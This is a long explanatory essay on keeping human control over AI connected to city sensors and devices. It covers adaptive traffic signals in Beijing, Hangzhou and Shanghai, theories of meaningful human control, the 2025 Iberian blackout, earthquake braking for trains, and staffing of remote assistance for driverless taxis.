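# Human control of high-stakes decisions when AI is connected to sensors, devices and cities

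## How connected AI makes decisions in a city, and what human control means

Cities, utilities and public agencies increasingly rely on connected systems, in which AI software receives data from networked sensors and can trigger actions by devices or people. A sensor, such as a camera or an electricity meter, turns something physical into data. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or traffic signal, carries out a command in the physical world. Software between the two estimates what is happening and selects a response. The most familiar use is traffic management, but similar systems run parts of power grids and water networks, send police to an address, and help agencies choose whom to investigate or fine.

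Human control over connected AI requires more than having a person in the process. An official can approve a recommendation without any means of checking it, and an operator can have a stop button that works only after the system has caused damage. The people affected need someone who can still understand, change and stop the system's decisions. Whether anyone can do this for a given decision depends on practical details, such as how fast the system acts and what the operator can see.

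### One decision, from camera to green light

A traffic signal is a small example of the whole process. An older fixed-time signal repeats a timing plan that engineers draw up from past traffic. Such signals have no system sensors, and they take weeks or months to respond to a change in traffic, according to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). An adaptive signal responds to current traffic. The US Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* describes a system that gathers real-time traffic data, assesses performance with an algorithm, and adjusts the signal. Engineers call this repeating cycle of measuring, deciding, acting and measuring again a control loop.

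Suppose a queue forms at eight in the morning on the road to a hospital. A camera films it, and image-recognition software extracts data such as the number of vehicles in each lane. A network carries the data to a roadside controller or a server in a control centre. There, a model, the part of the software that predicts and compares, works out whether different signal timings would improve traffic flow. Many systems adjust three quantities: the cycle (the time the signal takes to serve every direction once), the split (each direction's share of the cycle) and the offset (the delay between one junction's green and the next one's). The model's output is either a command, which lengthens the green automatically, or an alert, which a person in the control centre acts on or dismisses. After the lights change, the camera measures a new queue, which is partly a result of the system's last action.

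An error in the initial measurement carries through to the steps that follow. The US National Academies explain that adaptive traffic signals work from imperfect measurements because of the placement, number and accuracy of their detectors. If fog hides a queue from the camera, the count may drop to zero and the model may shorten the green light for the cars that are waiting.

*Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system in Tongzhou, a growing district of Beijing. Off-peak, each junction adapts on its own. As the rush hour approaches, the system links signals into a "green wave", so that a driver who has stopped once can pass the next three or four junctions without stopping. At the peak, it retimes the whole area together and diverts traffic at the edge. Average speed rose by 15.6 per cent and average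 travel time on main roads fell by 32.5 per cent, but staff of two Beijing municipal bodies helped to write the case study, so it is not an independent trial. The study also acknowledges that data collection needs to become more complete and accurate, and that the system could respond more flexibly to special situations. American results vary considerably. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists travel-time savings of up to 51 per cent on weekdays in a Phoenix pilot, but a little over 9 per cent across eight corridors in Florida.

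Staff keep several decisions, though nobody approves each green light. FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* offers sample requirements for agencies that buy such a system. Under these requirements, staff choose the objective, such as the greatest flow along a main road or queues short enough not to block a side street. They also set the longest and shortest time for each phase, and the software may not go outside those limits. They can order a group of signals to stop adapting. The signals return to a preset schedule, or to isolated operation, when a communications link fails or when more detectors fail than the staff allow. Such a fallback is a safe state, a tested condition to which equipment can return when the AI stops or fails.

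### City Brain

City Brain is the best-known attempt to run this loop across a whole city. The Chinese technology company Alibaba began developing it in 2016 in Hangzhou, where the system first adjusted traffic lights in one district. Many other Chinese cities, and Kuala Lumpur, later adopted versions. Hangzhou's system now covers 25 areas of use and monitors 475 indicators of the city's condition, according to Zhu (2025), writing in a local newspaper. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) describes the latest version, which added the language model DeepSeek-R1. It includes virtual assistants for residents and a monitoring service that has issued 2,434 risk alerts while processing 1,743 geological survey projects. The city says it aims to build an "urban intelligent entity", which Zhu explains as a system that perceives its surroundings,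 makes autonomous decisions and acts without waiting for a request.

Much of this is still information and advice, but the software acts most directly on traffic. *当科学之夜遇上智能交通* (翁 and 程, 2026), a Hangzhou newspaper report, describes signals that sense traffic flow and adjust the length of the green light, and cameras that reconstruct a vehicle's route and detect violations. Hu Linglong, who runs a traffic technology centre at a company in the field, says in the report that weather, sudden incidents and unstable equipment all become variables once a machine leaves the laboratory. Hangzhou's announcement of version 3.0 contains nothing on who approves a change of signal timing or who can reverse one, so residents could not learn from it how much control the staff have.

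Shanghai's police run a comparable system, though it isn't called City Brain, and the division of work there is easier to see. In January 2026 it covered 360 junctions. Shanghai Observer's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) gives the police figures: vehicles moved 12.9 per cent faster, congestion alerts were 96.7 per cent accurate, and alert response time had fallen to between 5 and 10 seconds. By July the system covered more than 1,200 junctions, and the average gain at junction level was 4.1 per cent, according to *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), a report by the state news agency 新华社. The gain may be smaller only because the police started with the worst junctions. Neither set of figures comes with an outside evaluation.

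Officers in Shanghai used to spend the rush hour going from jam to jam, retiming lights by hand. Software now does most of the timing, and officers spend more of the rush hour on enforcement and other street work. The software has also begun to propose larger changes, including new lane layouts, though people still have to rebuild the lanes. Near Changhai Hospital, it traced a recurring queue to a full car park, and the traffic police then coordinated 20 junctions over 1.7 square kilometres.

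### Equipment, persons and high stakes

A decision is high-stakes when an error in it can deprive someone of life, liberty, livelihood or an essential service. Most traffic signal decisions are not high-stakes. If a green light is eight seconds too short, a few drivers wait for the next one. But the same eight seconds can hold up an ambulance or leave an elderly pedestrian in the middle of the road, so the stakes depend on the circumstances as well as the device. The EU's AI Act defines high-risk AI by function. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), the high-risk category includes AI used as a "safety component" in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, meaning a part whose failure may endanger health, safety or property.

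Human control has to take different forms for decisions about equipment and decisions about people. Cutting power to one district to save the rest of the grid is a decision about equipment. It is based on data about voltage and load, and everyone in the district is treated the same, including a patient on a home ventilator who doesn't appear in the data. A decision to stop a driver, fine a cyclist or refuse a benefit depends on who did what and whether a rule applies, and the person may have an explanation that no sensor recorded. Automated decision-making, the use of software to reach or largely determine a decision, is already common for decisions about people. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, cites COMPAS, which estimates for US courts whether a defendant will offend again, and a Dutch system for detecting fraudulent child-benefit applications.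 Control over such decisions has to include a hearing for the person affected. A sudden power failure leaves no time for hearings, so people have to exercise control by planning in advance which districts lose power first and who keeps a supply.

One machine can do both kinds of work. On 1 May 2026 Hangzhou put 15 traffic robots on its streets. They make police hand signals in time with the traffic lights and use cameras to spot riders without helmets, according to Xinhua's *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026). The robot gives a rider spoken warnings and, if three have no effect, records the incident and sends the record to the traffic police control centre, according to La Nación's *China despliega robots humanoides para controlar el tráfico* (2026). Unlike directing the crossing, which is a matter of equipment, recording an incident concerns an identifiable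 rider, and a mistaken record could end up in that rider's police file. Officers still handle work that requires human judgement, such as accidents and serious violations.

### Four places for a person

Specialists commonly classify systems by the human's role in decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements and match each to uses in critical infrastructure, the services a society depends on, such as energy, transport and water. The last column of the table applies the same distinctions to a road junction.

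| Arrangement | The person's part | Uses in critical infrastructure (Sharma and Pursiainen) | Example at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | No routine part; the system acts within preset safety limits | Routine operation and instant stabilisation, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds or halting a chain of electrical failures | The signal lengthens a green within its limits |
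| Human on the loop | Watches the system act and can interrupt it or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady-state operation | An operator returns a faulty junction to its fixed plan |
| Human in the loop | Must approve before the system acts | Restoring or reconfiguring a service, where an error may cause major harm | An engineer approves a lane closure that the software proposes |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and escalation rules in advance | Crisis management and disaster recovery | Officials decide beforehand which routes an evacuation will use |

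The main practical difference is between the second and third rows. With a person on the loop, the system acts unless that person intervenes, whereas with a person in the loop it waits for approval. A person on the loop therefore depends on being able to override the system, which means rejecting, changing or stopping what it has decided. Sharma and Pursiainen expect one installation to use several arrangements at once or to switch between them. The adaptive signal combines several, since it runs from cycle to cycle without human input while an operator monitors it, within limits that engineers set months earlier.

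They base their assignments on crisis research and technical standards, not on trials. They assign crises to people because AI performs poorly in events unlike its training data, but they acknowledge that stress and overload also degrade human judgement in a crisis. To address this, they propose investing heavily in simulation and exercises.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would divide authority by risk alone. The AI could handle low-risk routine work by itself, humans would supervise moderate-risk work, and in high-risk operations the AI could only support a human who makes the final decision. This is a sensible default for a surgical robot, but it fails when a power grid is collapsing, because the stakes are as high as a city's decisions get and nobody can act within milliseconds. Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme handles that case better, provided people have set and tested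 the limits beforehand.

### What makes control real

A person can occupy any of these positions and still have no influence over anything important. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow the example of someone whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. That person is in the loop but has neither the information nor the options to steer the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mainly about autonomous weapons and extended their account to self-driving cars. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this theory they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

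The first is tracking. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts or reasons had been different, the behaviour would have changed to match. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well but was responding to snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf, a fault hidden by its good results on ordinary pictures. Tracking does not require anyone to operate the machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a later development of the theory, emphasises this match between behaviour and human reasons, whereas classic engineering theories of control focus on the causal link between controller and machine.

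The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that same person must be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control in this case, because no one in either group meets both requirements.

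Traffic engineers want the junction to let people cross safely as well as keep cars moving. If the cameras count only vehicles, the signal timing will be the same whether ten schoolchildren are waiting or none, so tracking fails even if traffic flows smoothly. The city could add a pedestrian detector or set a minimum crossing time that the model cannot shorten. It could also change the road, such as by building a footbridge, since under the theory the system includes its surroundings. Tracing requires someone, such as an engineer, who knows that the cameras work poorly in fog and accepts responsibility for answering complaints about the crossing. Tracing fails if only the supplier knows about the fog problem and only the city receives the complaints.

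Kozlovski objects to the theory on the grounds that weighing reasons does not always single out one action. A full bus and a crowd on the kerb may each have a good claim to the next twenty seconds without either outweighing the other. The model will still serve one of them, and the tracking condition cannot determine whether it chose correctly. Somebody has to decide which takes priority, preferably in public. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves point out that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

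Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual at the console. Human oversight means monitoring a system, judging its outputs and being able to intervene, and they argue that it is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the risk. For a signal operator, a command that returns the junction to its fixed plan will do. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so, by the same reasoning, is a correction that the software overwrites on the next cycle.
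- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. An operator who sees free-flowing traffic on a map, but not that half the detectors have failed, does not.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job watching autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A night shift in a traffic control room may not be very different.
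- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. If a city judges its operators by average vehicle speed, they have a reason to keep pedestrians waiting, and the results that Beijing and Shanghai publicise are mostly about vehicle speed.

In this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a city cannot make an operator responsible just by putting a name on a duty roster. If the operator could not have known about the danger or done anything about it, the operator is not to blame. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this view. In a simulated oversight task, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, but it does not show how well they oversee. Sterz and colleagues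 treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and do not settle how much is enough. They say it is weakened by several things, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same junction. A signal with well-chosen limits and an engineer who answers for them could meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's criteria even when the control room is empty, but the four conditions would have no overseer to apply to. An alert, well-informed operator, however, can correct problems at only one junction at a time, which is little help if the objective for the whole city leaves pedestrians out.

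### What connection adds to ordinary software

Connecting AI to a city's sensors and devices leaves people less room to catch serious mistakes, though these also happen in systems without sensors, such as a benefits office's computer. When a fixed timing plan takes weeks to revise, colleagues have time to object before it reaches the street. Shanghai's response time of 5 to 10 seconds is too short for that. A wrong assumption in a shared model can also be repeated at 1,200 crossings, whereas an officer who misjudges a light by hand delays only one. An office that decides in batches can consider between batches whether to go on, but a signal network runs through the night unless someone deliberately stops it, and each round starts from conditions that the previous one helped create.

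The outputs are also physical, and infrastructures depend on one another. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a small fault can spread through tightly coupled networks, often through electricity and communications, and cause a general outage. *When AIs become oracles* (Cugurullo and Xu, 2025) describes city brains that manage transport, safety, health and environmental monitoring on shared digital platforms, which adds more links. A benefits clerk can correct a wrong entry the next morning and pay what the office owes, but restoring power the next morning doesn't help a patient whose ventilator stopped overnight.

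## Decisions that must be made faster than a person can act

A person can control a decision only if there is time to make it. Before an operator can stop a fault, a sensor has to register it, a computer has to process the reading, and an alarm has to reach the control room. The operator then has to understand the alarm, choose a response and carry it out. Control in the moment is possible only if all these steps together take less time than the harm needs to occur:

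sensing + computing + notifying + understanding + deciding + acting < time until harm

Better equipment mostly shortens the first three steps. If an operator needs 30 seconds to make sense of an alarm and the damage occurs within 10, a faster sensor won't let them act in time. Enough time doesn't guarantee control, because the operator may still lack the right information or a command that works.

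Nuclear engineers check that people would have enough time to act before a design relies on them. For manual actions during a fire, guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls for timed demonstrations, in which staff carry out the actions as far as possible, and for enough time to finish before the fire has consequences. The US standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, listed in the GlobalSpec standards catalogue, sets the minimum times a plant's design must allow operators if its safety case relies on them. A city could similarly time its control-room staff in a drill.

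### When a grid loses a power station

On a power grid, the time available can be less than two seconds. European grids run on alternating current at 50 cycles per second, or 50 Hz, and the frequency holds steady only while generators supply as much power as customers use. If a large power station suddenly fails, the generators still running make up the shortfall from the energy stored in their spinning rotors. The rotors slow down, and the frequency falls with them. Engineers describe this store of energy with the inertia constant, H, which is the number of seconds for which the rotors could supply the grid's full capacity. In the first moments after the loss:

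rate of fall = (lost power / system capacity) × 50 Hz / (2H)

The factor of 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so a rotor that gives up 2 per cent of its energy slows by only about 1 per cent. Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 10 per cent of its capacity and H is 4 seconds. The frequency falls at 0.1 × 50 / 8 = 0.625 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds, which is too little time for a person to read an alarm and choose which districts to disconnect.

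Many grids have less inertia than this. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives an estimate of 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for Spain and Portugal at the time of their 2025 blackout. An isolated grid with that inertia would fall to 49 Hz about one second after the same loss. The formula leaves out the reserves that slow the fall, but these also have to start automatically.

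Grids therefore have automatic load shedding as a last resort, which disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. Devices called relays measure the grid's frequency and open a switch when it crosses a fixed threshold. A relay needs no AI, but it acts on its own measurements, as a connected AI system does.

People settle the thresholds years in advance. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) sets the outer limits. In continental Europe, shedding starts at 49 Hz with 5 per cent of a country's load and reaches about 45 per cent at 48 Hz, in at least six steps. If nothing slowed the fall in the example above, the sequence would end 3.2 seconds after the power station failed. The regulation requires grid companies to avoid adding intentional delay to the relays, which leaves no time for a person to confirm the cut.

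Within these limits, each transmission system operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid, designs its own defence plan in consultation with local network companies, regulators and neighbouring operators. The regulation gave operators until December 2018 to design the plans and another year to install the measures on their own grids. The detailed rules for load-shedding steps applied from December 2022. Storage plants that are drawing power must switch to generating or disconnect before any ordinary customer loses supply. The plan also lists high-priority users with special terms for disconnection. Unless national law defines them, a regulator or another designated body approves the list or the principles behind it. The regulation requires public consultation on several other proposals but not on this list, so residents may have little say in who keeps their supply.

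### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. Load shedding responds to frequency, but the panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes this blackout as the first caused by excessive voltage and Europe's most severe in over 20 years.

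Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it pulls the local voltage down. Generators and converter stations can adjust reactive power automatically, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (ESIG, 2025), the panel's slides on its earlier factual report. But in Spain, the slides report, staff had to issue commands to switch power lines and shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

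The table follows the panel's timeline, with some details from Power Magazine.

| Time | Event | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in two episodes; Spain reduces exports to France and reconnects lines | Operators |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power; voltage rises | Plant controls with fixed settings |
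| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW | Overvoltage protection |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW | Automatic disconnection |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW | Automatic disconnection |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding starts | Automatic defence plans |
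| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, stops | Automatic disconnection |

Only 27 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of the last link. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2026) explains why each disconnection led to more. Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When they cut output by 500 MW, they also stopped absorbing about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power). The transformer near Granada had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Each loss raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, where protective relays then disconnected more equipment. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the later disconnections, so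 this account explains the overall pattern better than the disconnection of any particular plant.

In the half hour before this, the grid had gone through two episodes of swings. The operators followed a protocol shared by the Spanish and French grid companies, and the swings died down, but the measures also raised the voltage. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that operators switched in 11 lines, which steadied the grid but worsened the overvoltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped. Voltages were still within the permitted range at 12:32, but in stopping the swings the operators had used up some of the margin they would need ten minutes later.

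When the voltage rose sharply, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. More was available, but staff did not have time to decide to use it and connect it before the collapse. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts continuously could have limited the voltage. The operators may not have had the right readings either. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kV, below the 420 kV ceiling that most of Europe uses. Overvoltage relays often measure inside the plant or its local network, at points that the control room generally does not monitor.

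Load shedding worked as designed but did not help, because it protects a grid against a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers can push an already high voltage higher. More inertia would not have saved the grid either. The panel's simulations show that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step, which supports the Spanish grid operator's view that inertia was not the cause (Red Eléctrica, 2025). The one-second calculation above therefore describes a different danger from the one that brought down this grid, but both develop too quickly for anyone in a control room to intervene.

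People took control again after the grid collapsed, and they restored Portugal's network by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by about 04:00. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed. Even when people have hours to decide, they depend on equipment that keeps working during the emergency, and voice communications broke down at local network companies and generators. The panel now recommends at least 24 hours of backup for voice links, independent of public telephone networks.

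### Trains and earthquakes

Earthquake warnings leave a little more time. The most damaging waves travel at a few kilometres per second, so they reach a train 50 km from the epicentre roughly 15 seconds after the earthquake starts. Detection takes up some of that time, and a dispatcher could hardly identify the trains at risk and radio each driver in the rest.

Metrolink, a commuter railway in Southern California, automates its first response to earthquakes. Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill* explains that the railway has linked ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's network of earthquake sensors, to the system that can brake its trains. Trains slow down or stop automatically when a warning meets preset conditions. In April 2025, a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near the town of Julian brought three trains to a halt. Inspectors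 then use the ShakeAlert data to find track that may be damaged, and crews check it and make any repairs before normal service resumes.

The sensors make mistakes. In December 2025 ShakeAlert warned phones around San Francisco of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. The director of Nevada's seismological laboratory said a faulty power system at one monitoring station was probably to blame, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). Designers also have to choose how much shaking justifies a warning. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) reports that they set the threshold for phone alerts at "weak" shaking. People in Oakland and Berkeley had received a warning about a distant earthquake that they barely felt.

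A low threshold makes sense for trains because an unnecessary stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes, while a missed earthquake could derail a full train. A stationary train is also fairly safe, although stopping in a tunnel may distress passengers. Load shedding is harder because the first customers to lose power are harmed even when the cut keeps the power on for everyone else, so its designers cannot simply set the threshold low and accept the false alarms.

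### Deadlines that people choose

Officials cannot postpone the deadlines set by a falling grid frequency or an approaching earthquake, but people chose many of the other deadlines in a city. A photograph of a cyclist without a helmet will show the same thing next week, so an officer has time to examine it and the cyclist has time to reply before the city issues a fine. Shanghai's police publicise their 5-to-10-second response to congestion alerts, but a traffic queue does not usually become dangerous if the response takes a few seconds longer.

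When police are sent to an incident, physical events set some of the deadlines and people choose others. If someone is bleeding, help has to arrive quickly, and it may be sensible to send a car before anyone has confirmed the report. Whether officers should search or arrest the person they find is a separate decision, which can often wait until they have looked around and asked questions. If a system combines both decisions in a single urgent alert, it unnecessarily applies the deadline for sending help to the decision to arrest.

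The same action can be automatic or left to people, depending mainly on how much warning there is. A district can lose power because a relay reached its threshold or because the grid company decided that day to cut it off. The European regulation that requires automatic load shedding also lets staff disconnect customers by hand, for instance when a power shortage becomes apparent the day before. The company must then send the regulator a report within 30 days explaining why it acted and what effect the cut had.

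Physical deadlines also depend partly on earlier choices. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same level, which left almost no margin between permitted operation and disconnection. Had Spain kept to the 420 kV limit, voltage would have had further to rise before those generators could disconnect, and operators might have had more time to connect reactors. The panel wants Spain to adopt the stricter limit. Extra margin costs money, and issuing fines more slowly requires more staff, but a city should consider both options before it accepts that only a machine can act in time.

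Another way to gain time is to recognise the danger earlier. Albustami and Taha propose software that tests possible events against a model of the grid, predicts which relays would disconnect next and looks for the cheapest quick action that would prevent it. In their simulations, which included a grid with 2,000 connection points, the method flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the time that relays take to operate. They have not shown that it works in a live control room, where data on relay settings may be missing, though the software identifies plants for which it has too little data to judge. A warning of this kind ten minutes before the voltage rose would have given the Spanish operators time to decide what to do.

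### Can rules made in advance keep people in control?

When a physical process leaves too little time for a person to act, the usual answer is to put a human in command, which means that people set the rules beforehand and the machine applies them. This gives engineers months to consult and calculate when they design a load-shedding plan. Under the European regulation, anyone can also complain about a grid company's obligations or decisions to the regulator, who must normally rule within two months. An exhausted operator with two seconds to choose which district to disconnect would probably decide worse, and could not explain the choice afterwards.

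The rules are weakest in events that their makers did not foresee. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a system facing new conditions may fail to act, or may fall back on a routine that no longer fits, as the Iberian load shedding did. The European regulation provides for schemes against voltage collapse, but two of the three types it names respond to low voltage, and the third is a general category that grid companies could define for themselves. The method for classifying grid incidents had a similar gap. According to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), high voltage counted as a violation only if it lasted more than 30 seconds. In Spain it exceeded the threshold for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage that helped to bring down the grid was not officially a violation.

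The panel had never seen a blackout of this kind in Europe, but many of its causes were familiar. In a presentation for EPRG (2026), the energy policy research group at Cambridge, Bialek argues that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. He blames slow manual equipment, poor design, and conventional power stations that delivered less voltage control than the rules required and faced no penalty for it. Such shortfalls had occurred in Spain before, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel also noted that the causes strongly resembled those of a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe. Red Eléctrica insists that it "did not fail", and the panel's remit did not include assigning liability. Still, the evidence suggests that people knew enough to write better rules and had not yet done so.

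The panel found that some overvoltage protection operated below the required thresholds and that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements. Other settings were reasonable for the individual plant but harmful to the grid. A relay protects a solar farm's equipment by disconnecting the farm, but when dozens of relays do this within seconds, the voltage rises for everyone else. Nobody had decided that the relays should act this way together, and approving each rule separately gave nobody control over their combined effect.

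AI could make these decisions harder for people to control. An engineer can read a relay's threshold, compare it with the regulation and correct it if it is wrong. If a trained model chooses the response instead, the people who approve it can test it on emergencies they have thought of, but they may not be able to predict what it will do in others. Approving the model would then give them less control than a regulator has when it sets the frequencies at which relays act.

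Rules made in advance can therefore keep people in control of the events they planned for, as long as somebody checks the installed settings, tests how the rules combine, and revises them after a near miss. The panel's recommendations go in this direction and include automatic control of shunt reactors, defence plans that recognise fast changes in voltage, and regular joint drills for grid companies and power producers. Spain's operator has since begun authorising renewable plants to help control voltage. But the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone carries them out.

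## One person supervising many machines

A supervisor may have enough time to help one machine but not fifty at once. Driverless taxis are the best-documented example. When a car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, for example because of an object in the road or a double-parked van, it can send a request to a person in an operations centre, which the industry calls remote assistance.

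Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 70 assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these agents respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the car's software can use or reject their advice. A human is in the loop when the car sends a question, but the software determines when to send one.

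Waymo's agents work from a shared pool. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US research organisation MITRE, contrasts this with having each agent follow a fixed set of vehicles. A pool makes better use of staff, because any free agent can take the next request, but the agent starts without knowing the situation and has to work it out from the car's sensors. Developers told MITRE that vehicles are at a complete stop when they request and receive assistance, so a car can be left standing in the road while it waits for an agent.

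### Load and backlog

Whether a team can keep up depends on its load:

load = (requests per minute × minutes per request) / number of supervisors

The top of the fraction is the average number of people needed to handle the requests. If the load is below 1, the team can clear a queue. If it is above 1, requests arrive faster than people can answer them, and the backlog grows for as long as this continues.

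Consider a hypothetical fleet with Waymo's staffing but invented request rates. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, 3,000 vehicles that each need help once an hour produce 50 requests a minute, so the load is 0.36 and the team looks overstaffed. Then an incident in one city causes 800 of the vehicles to send a request every 5 minutes. The total reaches about 197 a minute, the load rises to 1.4, and the queue grows by about 57 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request waits about four minutes for an agent.

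A real queue would eventually stop growing, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't usually send another request. But if each of the 800 cars sent its next request five minutes after its last answer, the queue would level off with about a third of the cars stopped at any moment.

Some requests have to wait even when the load is below 1, because they arrive unevenly. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing. With N agents, and with A standing for the top of the load fraction, the probability that a request has to wait is:

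P = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + X), where X = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

With 70 agents, almost no requests have to wait on the ordinary day in the example. About 5 per cent have to wait at a load of 0.8, and nearly 30 per cent at 0.9.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which is reasonable unless a single event affects a whole city. Goodall assumes that a vehicle needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, a rate taken from Waymo's 2018 record in California. At that rate, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, and if they all needed a remote driver at once, the entire national workforce could not serve them.

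In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) drop the assumption that requests are independent and calculate how many staff a remote centre needs when requests arrive in large batches. The service they have in mind sends one car's request to many people at once, each responding to a different simulation of what might happen next, but they note that disasters also produce batches. They still find remote centres far more efficient than a safety driver in every car. The economic case for sharing supervisors is therefore strong, and it gets stronger as a company pays for fewer spare staff.

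Pooling supervisors across places also saves staff. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024), one team covering three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams. When one place is quiet, free supervisors can help with requests from a busier one. But if requests from one city overload the shared team, cars in other cities may also have to wait, unless the company gives some requests priority.

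### Fan-out

Robotics researchers look at the same problem from the position of one operator. In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed an estimate of how many robots a person can control at the same time:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making useful progress after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the person has to spend on it. An ordinary car has a fan-out of 1 because its driver has to steer all the time. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so its fan-out is very high. In the hypothetical fleet, a car that needs 30 seconds of attention every hour gives a fan-out of 120. If it needs those 30 seconds every 5 minutes, the fan-out falls to 10, even though the agent is just as skilled.

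Even these figures are probably too high. Interaction time includes choosing which robot to deal with, learning or recalling its situation, solving the problem and entering a command. Olsen and Wood expect this time to increase with the number of robots, because the operator has more to monitor and more changes of situation to take in. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimated how many robots a person could handle. The paper's own model separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's actual ability sets an upper limit on the number of robots the operator can handle, and that number falls further below the limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. For example, an operator who trusts a robot too little spends time on it that another robot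 needs.

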